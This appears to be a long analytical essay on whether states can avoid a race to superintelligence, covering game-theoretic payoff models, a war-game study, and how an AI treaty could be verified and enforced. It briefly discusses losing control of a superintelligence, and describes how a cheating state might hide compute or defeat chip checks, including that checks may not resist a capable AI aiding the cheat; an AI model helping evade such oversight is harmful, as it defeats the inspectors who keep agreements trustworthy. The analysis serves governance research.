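With these figures, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. The threshold is this low mainly because the table gives a payoff of only 2 for racing against a rival that holds back. If that payoff were 12, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman give several reasons for thinking the payoff is low.

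Racing to build superintelligence could lead to war. Nuclear powers deter attacks because they can strike back, and a superintelligence would have to remove that ability to give one state decisive superiority. A state about to lose its deterrent might attack its rival's data centres first, hoping to keep the war limited. Spies could reduce this danger by stealing the technology, but then the leader would lose the lead it raced to gain.

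Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, but the United States considered attacking China's nuclear sites in the early 1960s and decided against it. A Chinese attack on American data centres would be much riskier than the Israeli raid, because the United States could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

Another reason not to race is the risk of losing control. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat the state that built it. Katzke and Futerman add that a state could build such a system before its rivals caught up only if AI's abilities jumped very suddenly, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. They do not estimate how likely this is.

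But a state that raced against a restrained rival would be under little pressure, so it could test its systems for longer than in a close race. Racing alone might therefore be considerably safer than racing together. This is probably the best objection to their table, because it raises the payoff for racing alone, which must be low for their argument to work. They can reply that the rival would not stay restrained once it noticed the other state racing, or that it might attack.

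They also argue that whoever controlled a superintelligence could overthrow the government, so an American victory might destroy the democracy it was meant to protect. American citizens would suffer a terrible loss, but the few people in control might not. China's leaders already face few checks on their power, so this argument gives them little reason to hold back. A table with one payoff per state doesn't show such differences between leaders and citizens.

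The assumptions that Katzke and Futerman borrow from their opponents may also be false. Sceptics mentioned in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) point out that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change anything. If AI's military benefits arrive gradually, other states can keep up and nobody gains a decisive advantage. This weakens the case for a race to superintelligence, as Katzke and Futerman say. But states could still compete for smaller advantages at smaller risk, and that competition might well be a prisoner's dilemma.

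It is also unclear whether leaders are well informed in the way the argument requires. Trump, for example, has called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax.

Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a case in which racing is rational. Suppose the United States believes that if it builds a superintelligence, it has a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also believes that if it doesn't build one, there is a 20% chance that China will, which it considers as bad as losing control. A state that cares only about survival would build it. An agreement would make restraint the better choice only if it brought the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10%.

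### How much danger makes restraint worthwhile?

The two-state example shows how little may separate the two games. In the original version, joint restraint lowered the risk of disaster by 7 percentage points and was worth 6,000 to each state, so each did better by racing for 8,000. If joint restraint lowers the risk by 10 points instead, it is worth 10,000 − 1,000 = 9,000. With everything else unchanged, the payoffs are:

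| | Rival shows restraint | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State shows restraint** | 9,000 | −2,000 |
| **State races** | 8,000 | 0 |

Restraint is now the best reply to restraint. The change happens at 9 points, and no government can estimate the risk from AI that precisely. Two sensible advisers could disagree about which game their country is in even if both reasoned correctly.

A trust dilemma can also require a lot of trust. In this version, a state should hold back only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will too, compared with one-ninth in *The Manhattan Trap*. Whether a state in a trust dilemma should hold back therefore depends partly on how much it would lose if its rival raced anyway.

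In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reach the same ordering of payoffs. In their final table, a state's outcomes from best to worst are that nobody races, that it races alone, that both race, and that only its rival races. They think that international cooperation reduces both the dangers of AI and the chance that an opponent gains decisive superiority. On that view, states will want to cooperate once they understand the risks.

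*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* allows for a leading state and a lagging one. Each can pause, which the model treats as completely safe, or race, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The best choices then depend on how bad a catastrophe would be, how far apart the states are, how much the winner gains, and how certain it is that anyone can build superintelligence at all. The paper finds four possible situations:

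| Situation | Leader's best choice | Laggard's best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Safe harmony | Pause | Pause |
| Trust | Match the laggard | Match the leader |
| Subversion | Pause | Race |
| Preemption | Race | Race |

In "subversion", which would especially frustrate supporters of a slowdown, the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the laggard sees a chance to overtake. Preemption is most likely when the states are almost level. By one measure, Chinese developers had nearly caught up in November, so under this model now is a bad time to pause. A pause is easier if the winner stands to gain less. It is also easier if there is doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, because neither state can then be confident of winning.

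The paper argues that although there currently seems to be limited room for a moratorium, the room is growing because people increasingly fear AI. It cites open letters and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Such polls may influence American politicians, but they are weak evidence of what China's leaders believe. The paper is an unreviewed preprint, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a call to prohibit superintelligence. Leonard Dung co-wrote both this paper and *Against racing to AGI*, so the two are not fully independent.

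### Is it an arms race at all?

Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, argued in TIME in 2023 that the comparison with an arms race is misleading, because one side can win an ordinary arms race but the winner of an AI race may be the AI. She compared an AI race to a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully, but one person considers sprinting because he thinks he would do it more carefully than Bob, who might sprint anyway.

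Grace's picture is persuasive if each extra sprinter makes the ice more likely to break. If one sprinter is enough to break it, someone who sees Bob start running has nothing more to lose by running too. The assumption that one is enough prevents harmony in the RAND model. Grace does not claim to know how much danger each additional racer adds. She lists this, along with how bad it is to come second, among the questions that determine what kind of game AI is.

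A simple calculation makes the argument more precise. Suppose that if nobody builds superintelligence, nothing changes, and each state gets 0. A state that builds it alone gains *W* if it stays in control and loses *D* if it doesn't, which happens with probability *P*. Against a restrained rival, racing is worse than holding back when

*P* > *W*/(*W* + *D*)

The threshold is 10% if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Several heads of AI companies put the risk at 10% or more, so by their own estimates the race could easily be a trust dilemma.

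The formula doesn't include how bad it would be to lose to the rival, because a restrained rival can't win. The usual warning about a Chinese victory is therefore not a reason for the United States to race against a China that is really holding back. But the harm from defeat does affect how sure a state must be that its rival will hold back. If *P* is 20%, *W* is 1, *D* is 9 and the harm from defeat is 1, a state should hold back when it is more than 44% sure that its rival will. If the harm from defeat is 5, it needs to be more than 71% sure.

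Models in which restraint is hardly an option lead to the opposite conclusion. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) analyses when competitors invest in AGI and deploy it, and finds a "suicide region" in which they deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by doing so. This region grows as the danger increases. An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, applies the idea to the United States and China, and argues that both know the technology is unsafe but each fears the other's victory more.

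In the RAND model, too, a country that expects its rival to accelerate will do the same, however great the danger. This reasoning holds only if the winner takes nearly everything and each side is convinced that the other won't stop. The Lowy article describes defeat as fatal, and concludes that trust is not enough and that states must change the conditions under which they compete.

### The case for racing

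Some people think states should race even if both could stop, and one reason is that they consider the danger small. If joint restraint lowered the risk in the two-state example by only half a percentage point, each state would gain safety worth 500 but give up 1,000. Both would then prefer racing to stopping together, so this would be a deadlock, and a treaty to stop would make both worse off. People who expect AI to cure major diseases will also count delay as a greater loss than in the example.

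Others fear the rival more than the technology. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that states with superintelligence would have complete dominance over those without it. Katzke and Futerman report that Amodei argued that year for a coalition of democracies that would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". In 2026 he called for a slower pace, but he still wants to keep China behind.

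A more modest argument is that a pause by one side would achieve nothing. After public figures called for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025, the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, pointed to Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion in pursuing it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* quotes the institute's warning that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". This is a good argument against unilateral restraint, but it doesn't show that joint restraint would be worse than a race, since a state in a trust dilemma would also race if its rival did.

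A rival's victory is most plausibly a disaster if it would be permanent and the rival's government is cruel. But the risk of that disaster has to be weighed against the risk that racing leads to a disaster for everyone. Someone who thinks Chinese dominance would be nearly as bad as extinction can reasonably accept a higher risk from AI than someone who thinks it would be merely very bad. Their disagreement is as much about values as about facts, and a model can't settle it.

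### Acting on the wrong payoffs

Governments act on their beliefs about the payoffs. They must also guess what their rival believes, which is harder. Suppose both states are in the trust dilemma with the 10-point reduction in risk, and each judges its own position correctly. But each thinks there is an even chance that the other expects a reduction of only 7 points and would therefore certainly race. Each can then be no more than 50% sure that the other will hold back. Both need to be 67% sure, so both race, although both would prefer that neither did.

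Precautions can produce the same result. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* points out that what one side considers reasonable hedging can look like aggression to the other. The American chip controls, which Beijing distrusts, are an example. Even within a single government, military planners, intelligence analysts and scientists may understand the same uncertainties differently.

Talk of a race can therefore help to cause one. When Trump says that regulation must not leave the United States behind China, Chinese officials have some reason to conclude that the United States would race even if China held back. As their confidence in American restraint falls, racing becomes their best response. Grace adds that talk of a race suits some of the people who engage in it. Most people have little reason to care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but researchers and investors who want fame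 and fortune may care a lot.

The United States continued its atomic bomb project after the threat that had prompted it was gone. American scientists worked on the bomb partly because they feared that Nazi Germany would build one first. Germany surrendered in May 1945, but they still carried out the first test in July, even though some had worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. By then the government wanted the bomb for the war against Japan. An AI programme that began out of fear of China could also gain supporters who wanted to continue it for other reasons.

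### What happens when rivals know more about each other?

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a race was always safest when nobody knew how capable anyone was. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) study states that compete to use a powerful military technology that could cause a disaster for all of them. They find that states may compete less if they learn that they are far apart in capability, but have more reason to take risks if they learn that they are close.

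They also find that races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. In the RAND model, a more decisive race would have a lower *x*. If *x* falls from 0.2 to 0.1 in the example, the head start is worth 32 instead of 24, and a cost of 30 no longer prevents a prisoner's dilemma. Exaggerated claims that a few months' lead will decide the future could have a similar effect if governments believe them.

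The effect of the gap between rivals depends on how hostile they are. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) models states that can either deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is far behind, the laggard does not use the technology unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close, it deploys the technology without waiting because this is its only chance to win. In that case, the shared danger falls if the laggard catches up.

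This complicates the case for export controls. A country that stays far behind may give up the race, but one that stays only slightly behind has the strongest incentive to take risks. If China is behind but capable and hostile, controls that slow it by a few months might make it less careful, though a delay of several years might still reduce the danger.

Safety research can also reduce risk less than expected. Stafford and his colleagues find that when states are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer may tempt them to start. A discovery that halves a system's danger does not halve the total risk if it also persuades a government to use a system it would otherwise have avoided. This is a reason to combine safety research with limits on deployment, but not to stop the research.

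A leader may also be able to trade discoveries for a rival's restraint. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the UN's nuclear agency, models a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact needs no outside enforcement if both sides gain more by keeping it than by breaking it. But when the rewards of being ahead are high, it works only for some sizes of gap between the rivals.

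### Lessons from a war game

Formal models leave out anger, confusion and bad luck, but the role-playing game Intelligence Rising includes more of them. In a standard game, two teams play states and two play technology companies. Each turn covers about two years, and in it a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among projects. Teams commit to their choices before they learn what the others have done, and they can keep some choices secret. They also have money and military, cyber and diplomatic power. At the end, a dice roll usually determines whether the most advanced AI is safe.

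Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew their findings from 43 games, played over almost 200 hours between September 2020 and July 2024. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to delay it for safety. No team delayed because of an imminent danger, although many players already knew about the risks of AI. Good endings almost always required coordination between competitors, and the chances were best when players recognised the problem early and built trust over several turns.

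In a few games, players agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI together. The facilitator then privately asked each team whether it would keep the agreement and told it how hard cheating would be, which depended on how much effort the teams had put into verification. Usually at least one team with a large research programme cheated.

These results fit the idea that states find it hard to stop, but the game's design made racing more likely. Players start in something close to a race, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the game as implicitly zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is another's loss. The game also has a last turn, after which nobody can punish cheating. Repeated-game theory predicts that players will defect in that situation, even if they would cooperate in a longer game. Players also face no real harm if they lose control of an imaginary AI, so they have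 much less reason for caution than a real government does.

The evidence has other weaknesses. The study's three facilitators also designed the game, decided which moves succeeded, and helped write the paper. Only 17 of the 43 games had completed written records. None of the games played in person took place in China, yet one finding is that China acts more consistently than the United States to reduce catastrophic risk. That finding probably reflects how the players imagined China more than how its government would act.

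Katzke and Futerman cite the game as evidence that a losing state might attack the winner. People who play the losing state often think of attacking, which is a reason to take the danger seriously. But the game doesn't measure how likely a real attack is, so it only slightly supports the low payoff for racing that Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma depends on.

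## Could other parties check that a limit is being kept?

Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. In a trust dilemma, verification only has to reassure the parties, but in a prisoner's dilemma it also has to make cheating unprofitable.

### What checking has to achieve

Let *q* be the chance that inspectors catch a cheat, *F* the penalty and *G* the gain from cheating. A state that follows only its own interest keeps the agreement when

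*q* × *F* > *G*

In the original two-state example, a state gains an extra 2,000 by racing while its rival holds back. If inspectors have a 50% chance of catching it, the penalty must exceed 4,000 to deter racing.

A rival can penalize cheating without a fine by racing too, which ends the agreement. Losing even one year of the agreement, worth 6,000, is a large enough penalty to deter cheating if the chance of detection is above one-third.

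A rival has to detect cheating before the cheater has won. A finished model is hard to take back because its owner can copy it and run the copies on ordinary hardware.

Inspectors can also accuse the innocent. Suppose one state in ten cheats, and checks catch half the cheats but wrongly accuse 5% of honest states. Out of 1,000 states, inspectors would accuse 50 cheats and 45 honest ones. In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) therefore suggest responding in steps. Inspectors would ask for an explanation, then investigate, then demand a temporary shutdown of the suspect computers, and penalties would follow only later.

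Baker and colleagues split the task into four questions:

1. Did the computers that a state declared really do the work it says they did?
2. Did that work obey the rules?
3. Did those computers do anything else?
4. Does the state have computers that it hasn't declared?

A cheat will break the limit wherever inspectors are least likely to notice. If inspectors would catch 90% of violations in known data centres but only 20% in hidden ones, a careful cheat would use a hidden one and face about a 20% risk of being caught. Using several independent methods to detect hidden data centres can raise that risk. Three methods that each have a 40% chance of success would together catch 78% of cheats.

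### Why most proposals count chips

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, running for weeks or months in large buildings that use a lot of power. The code and data take up little space, and electricity has many other uses. Very few companies can make the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory those processors need, and only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips.

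Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed an early system for checking training runs by monitoring these chips. He left out home computers because he thought policing them would be ethically unacceptable.

An agreement of this kind usually sets a compute threshold, a total number of arithmetic operations above which a training run is banned or needs permission. How long a run takes depends on the number of chips. Suppose each chip can do 10^15 operations a second and the developer gets 40% of that in practice. On 10,000 chips, a run of 10^26 operations takes

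10^26 / (10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds

or about 290 days. On 100,000 chips, it takes about 29 days. The next table gives the times for other thresholds.

| Operations | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^26 | 8 years | 290 days | 29 days |
| 10^27 | 79 years | 8 years | 290 days |

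A party that cheats with a large cluster can finish a run sooner, which gives inspectors less time to react, but a large cluster is also easier to find. Inspectors who came every three months and could see only what was running that day would catch a 290-day run but could easily miss a 29-day one.

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which would ban training above a set number of operations. Two set the limit at 10^27, one at 10^25 and one at 10^24. The strictest is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) by Scher and colleagues (2025). It would also monitor any group of chips as powerful as 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which could do 10^22 operations in 18 days at the speed assumed here.

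### Finding the chips

| Method | What it can detect | What a rival learns | Available today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registers and sales records | Missing or diverted chips | Where data centres are and how big they are | Partly; there is no common register |
| Satellite images and power records | Large undeclared data centres | Sites and their power use | Yes, above about 10 megawatts |
| National intelligence | Potentially any violation | Whatever its rival's spies obtain | Yes |
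| Inspection of data centres | Hidden rooms, tampering, chips that should be off | Equipment and layout, or far more if inspectors read the code | Yes |
| Records and attestations of what chips ran | Banned work on known chips | Ideally only "pass" or "fail" | Mostly prototypes |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any violation that staff know about | Whatever staff disclose | Yes |

A chip register would list the owner and location of every AI chip from the factory to the scrapyard, and inspectors would check a random sample. If a state has secretly moved a fraction *f* of its registered chips, the chance that a sample of *n* chips includes at least one of them is

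1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

Suppose a state has registered a million chips and diverted 10,000. Inspectors who ask to see 300 chips have a 95% chance of asking for one that isn't there. This assumes each chip has an identity that is hard to fake, since otherwise the state could show a substitute.

Sampling from a register cannot find chips that were never entered in it. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think much of the remainder is traceable too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, enough for ten hidden clusters of 100,000 chips each.

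New chips are easier to track, at least while so few factories can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible today. But US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says China is trying to build its own chip industry, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A register would therefore need inspectors in Chinese factories as well as records from TSMC.

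A state can also rent chips abroad. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power. A register that listed only owners and locations would miss those customers.

Some of the cooperation a register needs has begun, but only on one side. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that in November the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea and Britain, signed a declaration promising to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. China is not a party, and its foreign ministry said it opposed closed, exclusive groupings. The declaration may make smuggling harder, but it gives China no way to check on the United States.

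Satellites can find large data centres without anyone's permission. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or big chillers that look out of place on a fairly small building. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and a hundred chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

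Power records have a similar weakness. Electricity companies can see a steady load of 10 megawatts, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency miners use power in the same way. Inspectors also need the electricity companies' cooperation, and a cheating government could refuse it or falsify the records.

A state can hide even a large site by building it underground or underwater. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a hidden training run on the equivalent of 100,000 H100s is technically feasible underwater, but only under demanding conditions. Heat sensors would work mainly in shallow or calm water, so in other waters inspectors might have to listen for the site. Construction and maintenance would be harder to hide. An underground site would be much easier to maintain, and its builders could pass it off as a mine.

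National intelligence agencies can look for such places without the other state's consent. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than from its own work. But good counterintelligence can defeat spies, and a government often can't publish what its spies find without exposing them. Countries without strong intelligence agencies would then have to decide whether to believe the accusation.

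### Checking what the chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can visit to check that nobody has moved or altered them. They can also look for hidden rooms while a data centre is under construction and install tamper-evident cameras. But they cannot see what the chips are computing, and Shavit points out that developers use the same hardware to train beneficial and dangerous models.

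His solution is to make the chips keep records:

1. From time to time, software built into each chip saves a snapshot of the part of the model in its memory.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of the training, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors take a random sample of chips and ask for the transcript that matches each snapshot.
4. The two sides then check, in a secure way, that this training would really have produced the snapshot.

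Inspectors would work with coded fingerprints of the snapshots and transcripts, so they wouldn't need to see the model itself. They could also discover a banned run months after it took place. The design assumes that a cheater will break the rules only if it can still appear to obey them. It would not stop a state willing to throw the inspectors out.

The system fails if the developer can alter the records. Baker and colleagues describe chips that run only approved basic software and sign a certificate for each piece of work, recording which code and data produced which model. Nvidia and others already sell chips with some of the necessary features. But researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken such protections, and Intel counted 55 weaknesses in its own and AMD's protections in 2024. If a flaw is in the hardware, the only remedy may be to replace the chips. Replacing four million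 H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

The alternative is to leave the chips unmodified and attach separate devices that both sides have examined. Network taps would copy a sample of the data passing between chips, and sensors would measure the chips' power use. Computers that both sides trust would then rerun parts of the declared work and compare the results. These devices fit existing data centres, but inspectors might need millions of them, and a developer might find ways to fake training runs.

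Measurement error can also hide cheating. If measurements were accurate only to within 5%, for example, a state with a million declared chips could use 50,000 of them for something else, and those could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 58 days.

Each side will also worry about theft, because an inspection that exposed a frontier model's weights would give away what both states are racing to build. Baker and colleagues suggest testing models on a small cluster where one side guards the building and the other runs the computers, so that little more than a verdict can leave the building.

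*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) says such checks on data centres could be possible within a few years if governments made a serious effort. It offers much less hope of checking mobile devices in sensitive fields such as weapons. The clearest US–Chinese understanding on AI so far concerns the kind of system that would be hardest to check. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

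### The people who know

A secret project also needs people who keep quiet. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94%, compared with 18% for a team of 20.

The 1% figure is invented, and people don't decide independently whether to report a violation. A government can choose loyal staff, watch them and threaten their families. To counter this, inspectors could meet employees regularly in person, accept anonymous reports and offer rewards. They could also interview staff separately and look for contradictions. Such programmes need no new technology, so states could set them up quickly, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state determined to cheat.

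They would also become less effective as AI systems took over engineers' work. The remaining staff would include managers and the people who maintain the data centres, but fewer people would understand what the project was doing.

### How a fixed threshold erodes

Better methods let developers train an equally capable model with fewer operations. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the number needed to train a language model to a given level of ability halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of almost three each year. The next table rounds this factor up to three and starts with a model that takes 10^26 operations to train.

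| Years later | Operations needed | Chips for a 290-day run | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 10,000 | 10 megawatts |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3,300 | 3.3 megawatts |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1,100 | 1.1 megawatts |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 370 | 0.4 megawatts |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 120 | 0.1 megawatts |

If the agreement keeps its threshold at 10^26 operations, developers can obey it and still make large advances. After four years, a permitted run would produce a model that would have taken 81 times as many operations when the agreement began. If the parties lower the threshold each year to prevent this, breaking the limit takes fewer chips each year. In four years, a banned project would shrink from a site that satellites can recognise to something not much bigger than a shipping container. Faster chips and ways of spreading training over many small sites make the problem worse.

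Koopmanschap and Barten find that a fall in the number of chips needed to pose a danger affects some methods much more than others. A register still works because it tracks each chip individually, but the search for hidden chips breaks down. A register is therefore worth starting early, while a hidden stock of a few hundred chips still matters little.

The parties could also try to slow the erosion by restricting research on more efficient methods, although they would then have to check that restriction too. Baker and colleagues doubt that anyone can indefinitely prevent a given ability from spreading. They see verification mainly as a way to watch the newest models while societies prepare defences against them. On that view, an agreement that works for four years and then fails could still be worth making.

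### Could inspectors detect automated research?

*Pacing the Frontier* is about AI systems that do AI research, not about a single enormous training run. According to SiliconANGLE, its signatories say the tools needed to slow such research do not exist yet.

Automated research is harder to detect than a large training run. AI agents write code, run many small experiments and keep what works. Ten thousand experiments of 10^21 operations each would add up to 10^25, but each would be only a thousandth of MIRI's proposed limit of 10^24. The agents' work is also hard to distinguish from ordinary business, because a model that designs its successor may run on the same chips as one that answers customers' questions. Power measurements can help show whether a data centre is training models or using them, but not what it is using them for.

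The rule itself is also hard to write. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites a survey of 25 AI researchers, of whom 14 ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. They were sceptical that anyone could define useful red lines for it. One thought that the more concrete a red line was, the less it had to do with the danger people were worried about.

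Some versions of the limit would be easier to check than others. Amodei proposes that an AI company wait before using a new model to help build its successor. To check this, inspectors would need to know which model the company's researchers were using. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a post by the hardware company Amodo, includes a similar check in its list of claims that Amodo would like to make provable, which is that the model running on certain computers has passed particular tests. But an AI company could still use the new model on computers that the inspectors didn't know about.

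*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes examining people instead of machines. Independent auditors would periodically test whether a company's staff, working without AI assistance, still understood its research well enough. If they did not, the company would have to pause the work until it had corrected the problem and passed another check. This is a good measure because staff can't easily fake understanding in an unaided test. But a company could put forward its few best-informed people, and a rival's auditors would need to know a lot about its research to set good questions.

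The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposes that experts set thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move staff and computing power to safety research or useful applications. To verify that shift abroad, inspectors would have to distinguish research that makes AI more capable from research that makes it safer, but the same experiment can do both.

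IFP warns that without better tools, pacing AI development "could become a euphemism for pausing it". It is easier to check that a chip is off than to check what it is doing, so MIRI's draft treaty would require owners to switch off any chip whose use inspectors can't verify well enough, and to let inspectors confirm that it stays off. States that want a milder agreement therefore need better verification than states willing to stop.

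### Is it good enough already?

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) makes the most optimistic case for verification. It proposes that the United States and China place inspectors in each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors would walk around the offices and data centres, question staff, and have read-only access to messages, code and records of computer use. AI companies already keep detailed logs of the experiments their staff run, so inspectors could start with the jobs that used the most computing power and ask whether they were for research on making AI more capable. They could also check limits on how long AI agents work without supervision. To look for hidden projects, they would compare chipmakers' sales records with the chips they had seen.

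This arrangement requires no new inventions, and METR's team at Anthropic already has roughly this kind of access. It also handles automated research better than any measuring device could, because people who read the code and messages can see what an experiment is for.

The drawback is that each side would see most of the other's trade secrets. AI Frontiers replies that states can steal these secrets anyway, through hackers, bribed employees and compromised hardware. But stealing some secrets is harder than receiving most of them under a treaty, and sharing them would mainly hurt whichever country was ahead. Sharing could also make the race more dangerous if the agreement later collapsed, because the leading country would have less time to take precautions before others caught up.

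A Chinese inspector at OpenAI, or an American one at DeepSeek, would work for a rival, unlike METR's team. The host might hide its most important work elsewhere, so the proposal still depends on finding hidden chips.

The case against verification is strongest for hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a state is actively concealing them, though they consider the larger size difficult to hide. At the speeds assumed above, such sites could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 29 to 290 days, depending on their size. A secret project of that size would probably fall behind the open ones while everyone is racing, but it could take the lead if everyone else has stopped.

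A state might also be able to defeat technical checks. AI Frontiers reports that sceptics worry China could extract secret keys from chips or use lasers to change the data inside them. Baker and colleagues expect cheats to be able to get round both on-chip and off-chip checks until there is substantial further research. Scher and Thiergart (2025) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that it may be very difficult to build checks that could resist a highly capable AI working for the cheat.

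How much a hidden cluster matters depends on the limit. If the threshold is 10^27 operations, a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would need eight years to exceed it, and other states would have a good chance of finding the cluster first. Existing methods are probably adequate for checking such a limit for a few years. If the threshold is 10^24, the same cluster would need only three days. A limit on automated research is even harder to check. It probably can't work between rival governments today unless they let inspectors into the companies themselves, which neither would be likely to accept.

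### Who is building the tools?

Development has started on a small scale. Amodo says it is building a pilot system that uses network taps and repeated computation to check a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It also says that a start-up, Lucid Computing, is testing verification methods on H100 servers. A government-funded team tries to defeat those methods, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including the failures. Both accounts come from people who build these systems, but the opposing team's freedom to publish failures is a good safeguard in the Lucid tests. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has run a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined that used protected chips for confidential safety tests.

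All this is far from a working system between rival states. IFP wrote in August 2026 that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on technical verification. It recommends that a consortium of companies and government build test sites, offer prizes to people who can cheat without being caught, and construct a fully verifiable data centre. It also recommends research programmes at the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Neither Congress nor the agencies have adopted these recommendations as a programme.

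The official talks between the two governments are about a more modest step, an emergency channel for telling each other about serious AI incidents. Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed it in September. Two months later it was not yet operating, according to VOA, and the two sides still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. Such a channel could keep a misunderstanding from becoming a crisis, but each side would learn only what the other chose to report.

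Lack of money does not have to hold the research back. IFP estimates that an ideal cluster for developing prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars, about one ten-thousandth of what Anthropic alone has committed to pay for chips and servers.

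## Can an international agreement hold?

Inspectors can discover that a state has broken an agreement, but states also need a reason to sign one and stay in it. The economist Scott Barrett studies how treaties, mainly environmental ones, can supply that reason when nobody can force a government to obey. He argues that they last only if they are self-enforcing, meaning each member does better by staying than by leaving.

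### How a treaty changes incentives

Suppose there are ten states. Each state that holds back loses 10 but gives all ten, including itself, safety worth 3. A state that holds back alone loses a net 7, so none does, although each would gain a net 20 if they all did.

A treaty that comes into force only when enough states join can change this. If the minimum is four, each of the four members gives up 10 and gets safety worth 12. No member leaves, because that would end the treaty and its own gain of 2. But the six outsiders get the same safety without giving up anything. Barrett showed in 1994 that self-enforcing treaties generally tend to attract many members only when they achieve little more than the states would have done anyway.

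The negotiators could require all ten states to sign before the agreement takes effect, so that no state can enjoy the benefits from outside. But the other nine may not stick to this rule. If nine states had signed and the tenth refused, the nine would still gain 17 each by going ahead without it. The tenth can guess this, stay out, and gain 27.

Trade penalties make staying out less attractive. Suppose members stop trading with outsiders, and each broken trading link lowers both sides' payoffs by 2. If six other states are members, a state still does slightly better outside, with a payoff of 6 instead of 5. If seven are members, it does better by joining, with 10 instead of 7, and each new member makes joining more attractive to the rest. A treaty that starts with seven members would therefore draw in the other three.

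Payments can help bring in states that care less about the danger. If one state values each country's restraint at 1 instead of 3, joining leaves it 9 worse off but gives the other nine states safety worth 27 in total. They can pay it 10, and every state is better off. Inspection keeps members from taking the money and cheating.

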